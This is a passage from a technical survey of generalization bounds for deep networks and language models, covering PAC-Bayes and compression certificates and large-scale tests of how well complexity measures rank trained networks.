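The loss was the logistic loss, a smooth stand-in for the zero-one loss. The prior P was Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. That variance came from a list fixed in advance, and the failure probability was divided among its entries, as with a list of budgets.

The certified error was between 16% and 22%, depending on the architecture. Guessing would give about 50%, and a bound from held-out data gave about 3%. The norm-based Rademacher bounds that Dziugaite and Roy tried on trained ReLU networks were vacuous.

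The certificate covers only the randomized predictor, and even that predictor's mean differs from the original network after the second round of training. The certificate does prove that a large region of good networks lies near the solution that gradient descent found. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether gradient descent has to end up in such a region.

### Priors learned from part of the data

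Much of the divergence in these bounds arises because the prior contains no information about the task. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) therefore trained the prior's mean on a subset of the training data. They then trained a randomized network to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound and computed the certificate on examples that had not influenced the prior. They call the aim self-certified learning, because all the data can help train the predictor without setting aside a test set.

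*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists the error certificates from this method as 21.7% on MNIST and 90.0% on CIFAR-10 with a prior that uses no data. With a learned prior, they fall to 1.5% and 16.7%.

But Lotfi and colleagues also found that with the best bounds of this kind, the network learns almost nothing in the second stage. The divergence is then close to zero, which leaves roughly a Hoeffding bound for a network trained on one part of the data and tested on the other. When they applied that test bound to the prior alone, it matched or beat the published bounds with learned priors. The certificates are valid, but the penalty excludes what the network learned from the first part of the data, which is nearly everything it learned.

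### Compressing the trained weights

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) compressed trained networks with a standard procedure and obtained error bounds of 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet. The compressed ImageNet network took up 358 KB. The paper estimates that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 KiB. The simple formula above gives a bound of about 36% for such a network.

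The 2022 method of Lotfi and colleagues makes the network compressible from the start. They write its D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w, and a seed reproduces θ₀ and P. They then round each entry of w to one of a few values and continue training, adjusting those values too. Arithmetic coding, which gives common values shorter codes, stores the result in about

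dH + V(16 + log₂ d) bits,

where V is the number of allowed values and H is the entropy of the rounded entries in bits. With d = 1,000, V = 8 and H = 2.5, that is about 2,700 bits, or 340 bytes. Finally, they try different values of d and keep the one with the best bound, adding a few bits for the choice.

Their best MNIST bound without a learned prior or pretraining is for a network that takes up 0.38 KB. The table gives their bounds on the error rate, in per cent, at 95% confidence. Only the priors in the last column use any of the training set.

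| Dataset | Guessing | Best earlier bound | Compression | Compression after pretraining on another dataset | Compression with a prior learned from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

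These bounds are loose, but they depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of weights (500,000). Scrambling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible and its bound worse than the fully connected network's. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Full-batch and stochastic gradient descent gave almost the same bounds (75.3% and 74.7% for a residual network on CIFAR-10), which supports Wilson's view that the optimizer's randomness is not essential.

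The bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks tend to generalize better. They also certify only the compressed network, and Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether its performance can bound the performance of an uncompressed network.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The description-length bound doesn't apply directly because the tokens of a document are not independent and this loss has no upper limit.

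In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one example and its average loss per token as the loss. To cap the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens and a 10% share for the uniform distribution, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits, and the mixing raises it by at most about 0.15 bits.

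They then trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, in a highly compressed form. The change to each selected weight matrix was a product of two thin matrices, whose entries depended on a short list of trained numbers. This gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token on the loss, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and a bound of 96.41% on the error in predicting the next token. The bound for a GPT-2 trained without this restriction was 70.76 bits per token.

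These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the certified model performed poorly. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often generated ungrammatical text.

There are far more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts each token as a data point. Given any preceding text, the difference between the expected and actual loss on the next token averages zero. Azuma's inequality applies to sums of such differences even when they are dependent, and gives a bound of the same form with m as the number of tokens.

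With 1.2 trillion tokens, moderate compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits, without retraining them. The last column shows the simple formula's penalty for 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error | Approximate penalty in the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
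| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.50% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.85% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.26% | 20 points |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% | – |

The largest model has the worst bound because its penalty grows faster than its training error falls.

The guarantee covers more than simple word statistics. On a smaller dataset, Lotfi and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. When both predicted from the four previous tokens, the bound was 7.9 bits for GPT-2 and 22.4 bits for the Markov chain. The Markov chain's bound was higher because it has to store so many counts.

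However, the bound covers only new continuations of contexts in the dataset used to compute it, not new documents. If a context allows only one continuation, a model that has memorized it gets full credit. Memorization can't explain much of the result for LLaMA2-7B, since its 14 billion bits amount to about 0.01 bits per token. Lotfi and colleagues also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee low error on new text.

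Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked what happens when the dataset grows with the model. The best use of a fixed computing budget is roughly 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with N weights trains on D = 20N tokens. With b bits per weight, the complexity per token is about

C = (N/D) · b ln 2,

which doesn't depend on the model's size. Their theorem bounds the gap between the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model and the training loss of the original by

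C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (increase in training loss from rounding).

Here V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The older bound applied a factor of about ln V to √C instead of C.

For V = 50,000 and b = 3, C is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues estimate the four terms at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A typical training loss is 2 nats, so the certified loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. The training loss corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 7, the certified loss to 1 in 45, and guessing to 1 in 50,000.

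They evaluated the bound for the Pythia family of open models, rounded to 4 bits per weight, although the rounding failed for the largest model, which has 12 billion weights. The bound improved with scale only because the training loss and the two smallest terms fell. The C ln V and √(2C) terms stayed the same.

Finzi and colleagues argued that C itself falls by estimating a model's information content from its training curve. If a sender transmits the dataset token by token while sender and receiver train identical models, the length of the message is the sum of the losses at each step. Subtracting the final model's total loss on the same data gives an estimate of what the model has learned. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of N, so the information per token falls as models grow. It gives worse bounds than counting bits for all the Pythia models, and extrapolation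 suggests that it would give better ones only above 20 to 30 billion weights. It is also weaker evidence than a stored file, because it relies on an approximation for the shortest description of the data given the model. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate doesn't explain why training curves have this shape.

### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

To certify a network f without modifying it, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a second network h that is easier to certify. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two must give different labels. Therefore

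L(f) ≤ L(h) + Pr[f and h give different labels].

Any of the methods above can bound L(h). Estimating the disagreement requires no labels, so one counts how often the two networks disagree on inputs that neither trained on, then applies an exact binomial bound.

The original networks were a convolutional network for MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and a residual network, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. With compressed surrogates, the certified errors were 3.45% and 35.06%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate's own bound was 20.15%, and disagreement between the surrogate and the original network added the other 15 points. A norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18 was about 4 × 10^21 per cent.

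Compression contributed little to the surrogates, though. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was a network trained on half of the training set, with an added component of only 0.03 KB, or roughly 240 bits. Bazinet and colleagues say this component improved the network marginally, if at all. The randomized surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a divergence of 1.62 nats, or about 2 bits, from its learned prior. The tightest certificates, 1.79% and 17.36%, came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the labelled data and tested on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues point out that this is a test-set bound.

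They also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. On a loss that can't exceed 0.18, the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The method is perhaps most useful for comparing two versions of a model when neither has an informative bound of its own. For both language models, Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee that rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

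### Comparison with a held-out test

If the roughly 9,000 images for measuring disagreement had labels, one could test the original ResNet-18 on them. If it misclassified 5.84% of them, Hoeffding's inequality would certify an error of at most 7.4% at 99% confidence. The table compares this bound with the CIFAR-10 certificates above. The third column gives the labelled data whose influence on the certified predictor or its surrogate is left out of the complexity penalty. The surrogate bounds and the held-out test have 99% confidence, and the compression bounds have 95%.

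| Method | Certified predictor | Data not counted in the penalty | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, prior without data | Randomized | None | 90.0% |
| Compression | Compressed | None | 58.2% |
| Compressed surrogate | Original | Half of the training set | 35.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | Original | The whole subset | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes, learned prior | Randomized | Part of the training set | 16.7% |
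| Compression, learned prior | Compressed | Part of the training set | 16.6% |
| Held-out test | Original | The whole training set | 7.4% |

A test set is a simpler way to certify an image classifier than a complexity bound. It gives a much tighter bound on the error, and that bound applies to the network people actually use. A complexity bound is useful mainly for what it shows about training. If the prior uses no data, a low bound proves that the network's fit has a short description, so the network can't have just memorized its training labels. A good test result is also evidence against memorization, but it doesn't measure how much information the network needed to fit the data.

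For language models, the bounds can also have a practical advantage over a held-out test, which is misleading if the test text was already in the training data. Outsiders often can't check whether it was. The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 hold even though Lotfi and colleagues didn't know its training data, because the bounds cover every model that the code can describe.

### Where the error in a compression bound comes from

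Zhang and Louis's criticism of compression bounds, described earlier, is based on repeating the 2022 method with training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the rounded network's training error rose toward its test error, while the divergence barely changed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

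The published numbers for ImageNet support them. By the simple formula, the 46.3 KB that Lotfi and colleagues needed there adds only about 32 points to the bound, so roughly 60 of its 93.5 points come from the compressed network's training error. For the 0.38 KB MNIST network, a similar calculation with a sharper inequality gives a training error of about 4%, so the penalty makes up more than half of the 11.6% bound.

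The flat divergence is not very surprising, because the code length depends mainly on d, the number of trained values. A network with a fixed d can't store more as the data grows, so its training error has to rise instead. Lotfi and colleagues choose d separately for each problem, so the code length can adapt to the data. But this doesn't answer the main objection, because the certified network, unlike the original, does not fit its training data almost perfectly.

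### The probability of fitting the data

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound from the 2020 work of Valle-Pérez and Louis that does not use trained weights. It uses the marginal likelihood p(S), which is the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set S correctly. Let the prior P be the distribution of the random weights, and let Q be P restricted to weights that fit S. For weights that fit S, the density of Q is 1/p(S) times that of P, so the divergence of Q from P is ln(1/p(S)).

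The training error under Q is zero. The version of the PAC-Bayes theorem that Dziugaite and Roy use then shows that the average true risk is at most

1 − exp( −(ln(1/p(S)) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

With 10,000 examples, two classes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.8% if p(S) is 2^−1000. If coin flips set the labels and random networks produce every labeling equally often, p(S) is 2^−10,000 and the bound is 50.1%, almost exactly the true error rate of 50%.

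Such probabilities are far too small to estimate by drawing networks at random. Zhang and Louis instead used a Gaussian process, which describes the random functions that a network computes as its layers become infinitely wide. For a ResNet-50 architecture and two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was close to the measured test error. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and matched how quickly the error fell on each as the training set grew. It also rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels.

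The bound applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may not behave like the one that training produces. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the task. On some datasets, feature learning strongly affects how fast the error falls with more data. For a given architecture and training set, the bound is the same for every optimizer and learning rate, so it can't explain why one training method leads to a lower test error than another.

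## Do the measures track generalization across trained networks?

If a complexity measure explains generalization, networks with lower values should tend to have smaller generalization gaps. Researchers have tested this first on small collections of trained networks and later on more than 10,000. Several norms can distinguish between networks that learned and networks that memorized. They are much less reliable at ranking networks that all learned something. In the most demanding of these tests, every measure got some comparisons completely wrong.

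### Random labels, spoiled solutions and wider networks

Neyshabur and colleagues measured norms as well as sharpness for the VGG networks they trained on true or random labels. They computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, and the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ path norms, and corrected each for the margin that 95% of the training examples reached. All four were higher for networks trained on random labels, and the difference grew with the size of the training set, as it should if the measures track generalization.

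They also compared networks that fit the same data equally well but generalize differently. To get these, they trained each network on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a different number of randomly labelled ones. The networks fit all the labels, so each fit the original 10,000 images perfectly. Test error and the norms both rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone tracked test error poorly, but among networks with the same expected sharpness, those with higher test error had a larger PAC-Bayes divergence.

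This is weaker support for the norms than it may seem. Extra random labels force a network to memorize, so the experiment still compares networks that memorize more with networks that memorize less. Ordinary differences between networks, such as width, may not affect generalization in the same way.

The measures did not explain why test error kept falling in networks wider than 128 hidden units. Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment described earlier, in which test error kept falling after the network had passed the 32 hidden units it needed to fit the training data. The margin-corrected norms fell too, up to 128 units. Beyond that, the Frobenius norm and the ℓ₁ path norm rose while test error continued to fall. The ℓ₂ path norm kept falling, but its capacity bound also contains the number of hidden units, and with that factor it can't explain the lower error either. The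 spectral bound has the same problem. Even the combination of sharpness and norm improved only up to 128 units.

### Seven hyperparameters at once

An experiment that changes only the width has another weakness. Width might affect both the measure and the gap, so that the two move together although neither influences the other. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, therefore varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training. Each had three possible values:

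- batch size: 32, 64 or 128 examples
- dropout: 0%, 25% or 50% of units
- depth: 2, 4 or 8 blocks of convolutional layers
- width: 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer
- optimizer: stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), Adam or RMSProp
- learning rate and weight decay: three values each, adjusted to the optimizer

This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network for each on CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. They computed about 40 measures on these networks.

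Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, and the few networks (under 5%) that never got there were discarded. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Data augmentation was left out for a similar reason. Even so, the tiny remaining differences in loss predicted the gap better than the norm of the weights did.

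### Kendall's rank correlation

Let μ_i be the complexity of network i and g_i its generalization gap. For N networks, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ sign(μ_i − μ_j) · sign(g_i − g_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different networks. A pair adds 1 if the network with the higher μ also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. If there are no ties, a measure orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly. A τ of 0.5 therefore means 75% of pairs, and a τ of 0 is no better than guessing.

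A measure can have a high τ just by tracking depth. Deeper networks generalized better in this study, so a measure that perfectly reflected depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.36, although it would give no information about which of two networks of the same depth generalizes better.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within groups of three networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. Each hyperparameter has 3⁶ = 729 such groups, and its ψ is the average of their τ values. Ψ is the mean of the seven ψ values. The measure that reflects only depth has a Ψ of 0.11, because it provides no information about the effects of the other six hyperparameters.

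| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ | ψ for depth | ψ for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (norm and expected sharpness) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
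| Variance of gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Bound based on worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The spectral bound ordered only about 23% of the pairs correctly, and its ψ was negative for all seven hyperparameters. It failed on depth because a deeper network has more spectral norms to multiply. Surprisingly, it also failed on dropout. More dropout usually reduced the generalization gap but increased the spectral bound, the distance from initialization and the norm of the weights. Using zero instead of the initial weights as the reference matrices improved the spectral bound's correlation, but the correlation remained negative.

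Magnitude-aware sharpness did best, ordering about 74% of the pairs correctly. This measure is 1/α, where α is the largest fraction such that changing every weight by up to α times its own size never raises the training error above 10%.

The last row of the table is a benchmark that adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gap, which no real measure could use. Jiang and colleagues point out that magnitude-aware sharpness beats this benchmark, but it does so only on Ψ. The noisy gap is far better over all pairs. Networks that differ in one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so 2 points of noise can easily reverse their order.

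Some measures of training itself also tracked the generalization gap. Networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.26). The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a positive ψ for every hyperparameter.

### Can a correct bound have a negative correlation?

A negative correlation does not refute the theorem behind the spectral bound, because the theorem only gives an upper limit on each network's gap. Suppose two networks have bounds of 0.50 and 0.30 and gaps of 0.10 and 0.15. Both bounds hold, although they put the networks in the wrong order. Vacuous bounds permit any order, and Jiang and colleagues note that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for the networks people used.

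The correlation refutes the explanation that some of these 2,187 networks generalize better than others because their spectral complexity is lower. Low spectral complexity could still help explain why they generalize at all. Every network learned from true labels, and all of them might have much lower spectral complexity than the same networks trained on random labels, as in the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues.

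A measure can correlate positively with generalization without providing a guarantee, and the best measure in the table is not a bound. Jiang and colleagues derived a bound from magnitude-aware perturbations, but it ranked networks no better than the original PAC-Bayes measures. Only the size of the tolerated perturbation, used alone, ranked them better. Tighter bounds also don't necessarily rank networks better. The bound based on worst-case sharpness should always be looser than the one based on expected sharpness, yet it had the higher correlation.

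Another way to test a measure is to add it to the training loss as a penalty and see whether generalization improves. Jiang and colleagues argue that a failure would be only weak evidence against the measure, because the penalty could make the loss harder to minimize, or the optimizer might already be keeping the measure low without it.

### The conditional-independence test

Ψ reduces the influence of shared causes but does not remove it. If less weight decay raises both μ and the gap, μ will have a high ψ for weight decay even if μ has no effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test from causal inference.

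Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing which of two networks has the higher μ reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. This reduction is the mutual information between the two facts. Dividing it by the total uncertainty about which network has the larger gap gives a score between 0 and 1. If μ only reflects depth, it adds nothing once the depths of both networks are known, and the score falls to zero. Jiang and colleagues computed the score for every choice of up to two known hyperparameters and kept the lowest value.

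Magnitude-aware sharpness scored highest among the main measures, at 0.054, which means it removed about 5% of the uncertainty. The true gap with 5 points of noise scored 0.050, and the parameter count scored zero. The spectral bound scored higher than the path norm, 0.036 to 0.024, because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure that is usually wrong can score as high as one that is usually right. Much of the spectral bound's information was about depth. It scored 0.08 when depth was the one known hyperparameter and at least 0.20 when any other hyperparameter was known instead.

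The test can't establish that a measure causes good generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that fixing two hyperparameters leaves the other five free to act as shared causes of the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven doesn't solve this, because it identifies both networks exactly and leaves no uncertainty about which has the larger gap. Every measure would then score zero, including a causal one. The test also assumes that hyperparameters affect the gap only by changing some complexity measure, which is part of what one wants to find out.

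### From the average to the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging results across settings. They argue that a theory of generalization is only as strong as its weakest part, and that an average can hide a complete failure. For example, a measure that always orders networks correctly in nine settings and always incorrectly in a tenth is right 90% of the time on average, but it is worse than a coin flip in the tenth setting.

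Their own experiments varied the learning rate, depth and width (five values each), the training set size (from 6,250 to 50,000 examples) and the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the 1,000 combinations. Each comparison took two combinations that differ in one respect and paired every network from one with every network from the other, giving 100 pairs. A measure's sign-error is the weighted share of these pairs that it orders incorrectly, and its robust sign-error is its highest sign-error in any comparison.

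Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also discarded pairs of networks whose test errors were too close to tell apart, since chance determines the order of such pairs. Discarding them lowered the average sign-error of many measures but did not help in the worst cases.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of trained networks. Each measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong on every pair. Every measure's robust sign-error, the error rate in its worst comparison, was therefore 100%, whereas a coin flip would give 50%.

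This criterion is strict, because a single failed comparison among thousands is enough for a measure to fail it. It is most useful for finding where a measure fails. The results differed greatly depending on which factor was varied.

Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalization gap, partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided each measure by the square root of the number of examples. But the norms can also grow with more data. In some shallow, narrow networks, the product of Frobenius norms grew so fast that the measure rose while the gap fell.

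**Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others in the networks of Dziugaite and colleagues. But in those of Jiang and colleagues, the spectral bound and the distance from initialization usually moved in the wrong direction when the learning rate changed (ψ = −0.67 and −0.72). The two sets of networks are quite different. Dziugaite and colleagues used one optimizer and no dropout or weight decay, and they warn that such choices can change how a measure responds.

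**Width.** The networks were all so large that changing their width hardly affected test error, so only 328 of 4,000 comparisons had a large enough difference to be worth testing. Among those 328, the worst-case sign-error was close to 100% for every measure.

When the networks being compared differed in depth, many measures failed in most comparisons, though some based on PAC-Bayes theory did well in a sizeable share of them. Almost all the failures of one closely examined magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measure were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path norm ordered the networks correctly in every comparison.

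Such failures can be quite specific. On SVHN, a PAC-Bayes measure made errors in only ten depth comparisons, all between very wide networks with low learning rates and just 6,250 training examples. An average over all comparisons would hardly reflect these errors, but they are a good starting point for improving the measure.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to all 1,000 combinations that minimized the worst-case error. Many measures gave a lower worst-case error than a constant guess, and those based on flatness and path norms were among the best. These two families also did well on average in both studies, while the spectral measures did badly in both. The measures evidently contain some information about generalization, though none is reliable everywhere.

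### When the test data come from another source

All of these experiments drew the training and test images from the same source, as the theory assumes. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, repeated them without that assumption, covering more than 10,000 hyperparameter configurations and over 40 measures. They trained some networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted or perturbed versions of its test images. For these networks, the gap is the accuracy on the training images minus the accuracy on the altered ones.

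Many norm and margin measures correlated negatively with both the ordinary gap and the gap on altered images. Sharpness measures mostly correlated positively with both, often more strongly with the gap on altered images. Other measures, including those of gradients and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy), were useful only on altered images. Most of their correlations with the gap on altered images were positive, while those with the ordinary gap were weak and of mixed sign.

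Nakai and colleagues then fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used PACS and VLCS, two collections of images from four sources each, and tested each network on a source it had not trained on. Sharpness and gradient measures were again among the strongest predictors, but with the opposite sign, so sharper networks had smaller gaps.

They suggest that a pretrained network already lies in a broad flat region, and that adapting it well to a new task may require moving to a sharper point inside that region. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. The length of training may also explain the negative correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap. These networks all trained for 5,000 steps instead of stopping at a fixed loss, so some probably fitted the data more closely than others. The study's basic sharpness measure is the rise in loss after one step along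 the gradient, which for a small step is proportional to the gradient's length. A network that has not finished fitting its data tends to have longer gradients and a smaller gap, which alone could produce the negative correlation. The fine-tuning experiments also varied only the learning rate and weight decay, and used one random seed.

A correlation can reverse between architectures even when the test data stay the same. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tested a classical estimate of the gap that compares the variance of the gradients with the curvature of the loss. On a reduced version of MNIST, the estimate's rank correlation with the gap ranged from −0.63 to 0.28 across four kinds of small network. The correlation was high only when a network had many more weights than training examples and so behaved almost like a linear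 model during training.

Nakai and colleagues conclude that no measure is reliable in every setting and advise using several at once. That seems sensible, although measures that share a weakness would fail in the same settings. They also caution that their networks were small or medium-sized, so the results may not hold for large transformers.

### Similar test error, very different measures

Rank correlations don't reflect how much a measure changes. To examine the size of the changes, Zhang and Louis varied one training setting at a time, kept the data and the architecture fixed, and looked for cases where a measure changed a lot but the test error barely changed.

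The path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier studies, was very sensitive to the optimizer and learning rate. For a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, it started at about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate of 0.01, it was near 0.1 and had no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

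Changing the learning rate can also reverse how the path norm responds to label noise. Zhang and Louis randomized a growing share of the training labels, which raises the test error. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the labels got worse, but with a learning rate of 0.1, it rose. Neither experiment alone shows how the path norm responds to noisy labels in general.

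Zhang and Louis propose an explanation based on linear regression, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Suppose training picks the fit with the smallest ℓ_p norm (the p-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power p), for some p above 1 and at most 2. As the training set grows, the ℓ_r norm of that fit keeps changing in one direction if r is less than 2(p − 1), but levels off if r is greater. The ℓ₁ norm therefore keeps changing when p = 1.8, where the threshold is 1.6, but levels off when p = 1.2, where the threshold is 0.4. Changing the optimizer or learning rate may similarly change which norm training implicitly keeps small in a deep network, and so change the trend in the measured norm. Zhang and Louis present this as an analogy, not a proof for deep networks.

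The PAC-Bayes measure that combines norm and sharpness was much less sensitive to these settings, but unlike the marginal-likelihood bound, it gave almost no indication of which dataset was harder. For a ResNet-50 with fixed settings, its values were nearly identical on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely.

Zhang and Louis compared the measures more systematically by taking pairs of networks whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point and computing the factor by which each measure differs within a pair. The table gives the typical factor across two datasets and three architectures.

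| Measure | Typical factor at nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes measure (norm and sharpness) | 1.7 |
| Norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |
| Same product, reduced to a typical value per layer | 2.4 |

The last two rows show a problem with this score. For networks of the same architecture, the typical value per layer increases with the product, so both measures rank the networks identically. Yet the product varies by a factor of 10²⁸ and the typical value by a factor of 2.4. The size of this variation affects the numerical value of a bound that contains the product, but not how well a measure ranks networks.

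### Should a measure depend on the optimizer?

Zhang and Louis acknowledge that many researchers would see sensitivity to the optimizer as a strength. If the optimizer's implicit bias affects how well a network generalizes, a measure that ignores the optimizer, such as the marginal-likelihood bound, can't help anyone choose between training methods.

They reply that they object only to measures that change greatly while the predictions and test error stay essentially the same. They recommend comparing optimizers at matched points in training, such as when each network first fits all its training data, or making a change that provably does not alter the function the network computes.

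The exponentially rising learning rates described earlier meet that standard, because they inflate the weights of a scale-invariant network without changing its function. When Zhang and Louis applied them to such a network on MNIST, the test error hardly changed, but path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, an increase that can't be defended as useful information about the optimizer.

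The experiments with Adam and momentum are less conclusive. Two networks with a test error of 8% can misclassify different images, so similar test errors don't prove that the optimizer left the function unchanged. The path norm might reflect a real difference between the functions that doesn't affect accuracy. In that case, it would measure more than the scale of the weights, but it would still be a poor guide to the generalization gap.

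## Do the bounds still work when a model fits its training data perfectly?

A bound that explains generalization should fall as the training set grows, but for networks that fit almost all their training data, some norm-based bounds rise instead. Nagarajan and Kolter found this in experiments and then proved that, in some settings, no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can explain low test error. Researchers have since found bounds that work for perfect fits, but so far mainly for linear models.

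### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using a batch size of 1. They stopped training once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which made networks trained on different amounts of data comparable. As the number of training examples m grew, test error fell as about m^−0.43, while the spectral bound and its PAC-Bayesian version grew at least as fast as m^0.68.

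Both bounds divide by √m, but the norms in them together grew faster than √m. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The distance still grew as about m^0.35 with the squared loss, so its growth was not due only to the cross-entropy loss, which larger weights can always reduce.

The table shows how the results depend on batch size and depth. The last two columns give the factor by which each quantity changes when the training set grows tenfold.

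| Network | Growth of the bounds | Test error | Bounds, 10 times the data | Test error, 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | m^0.68 | m^−0.43 | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | m^−0.23 | m^−0.44 | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.066 at best | m^−0.35 | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

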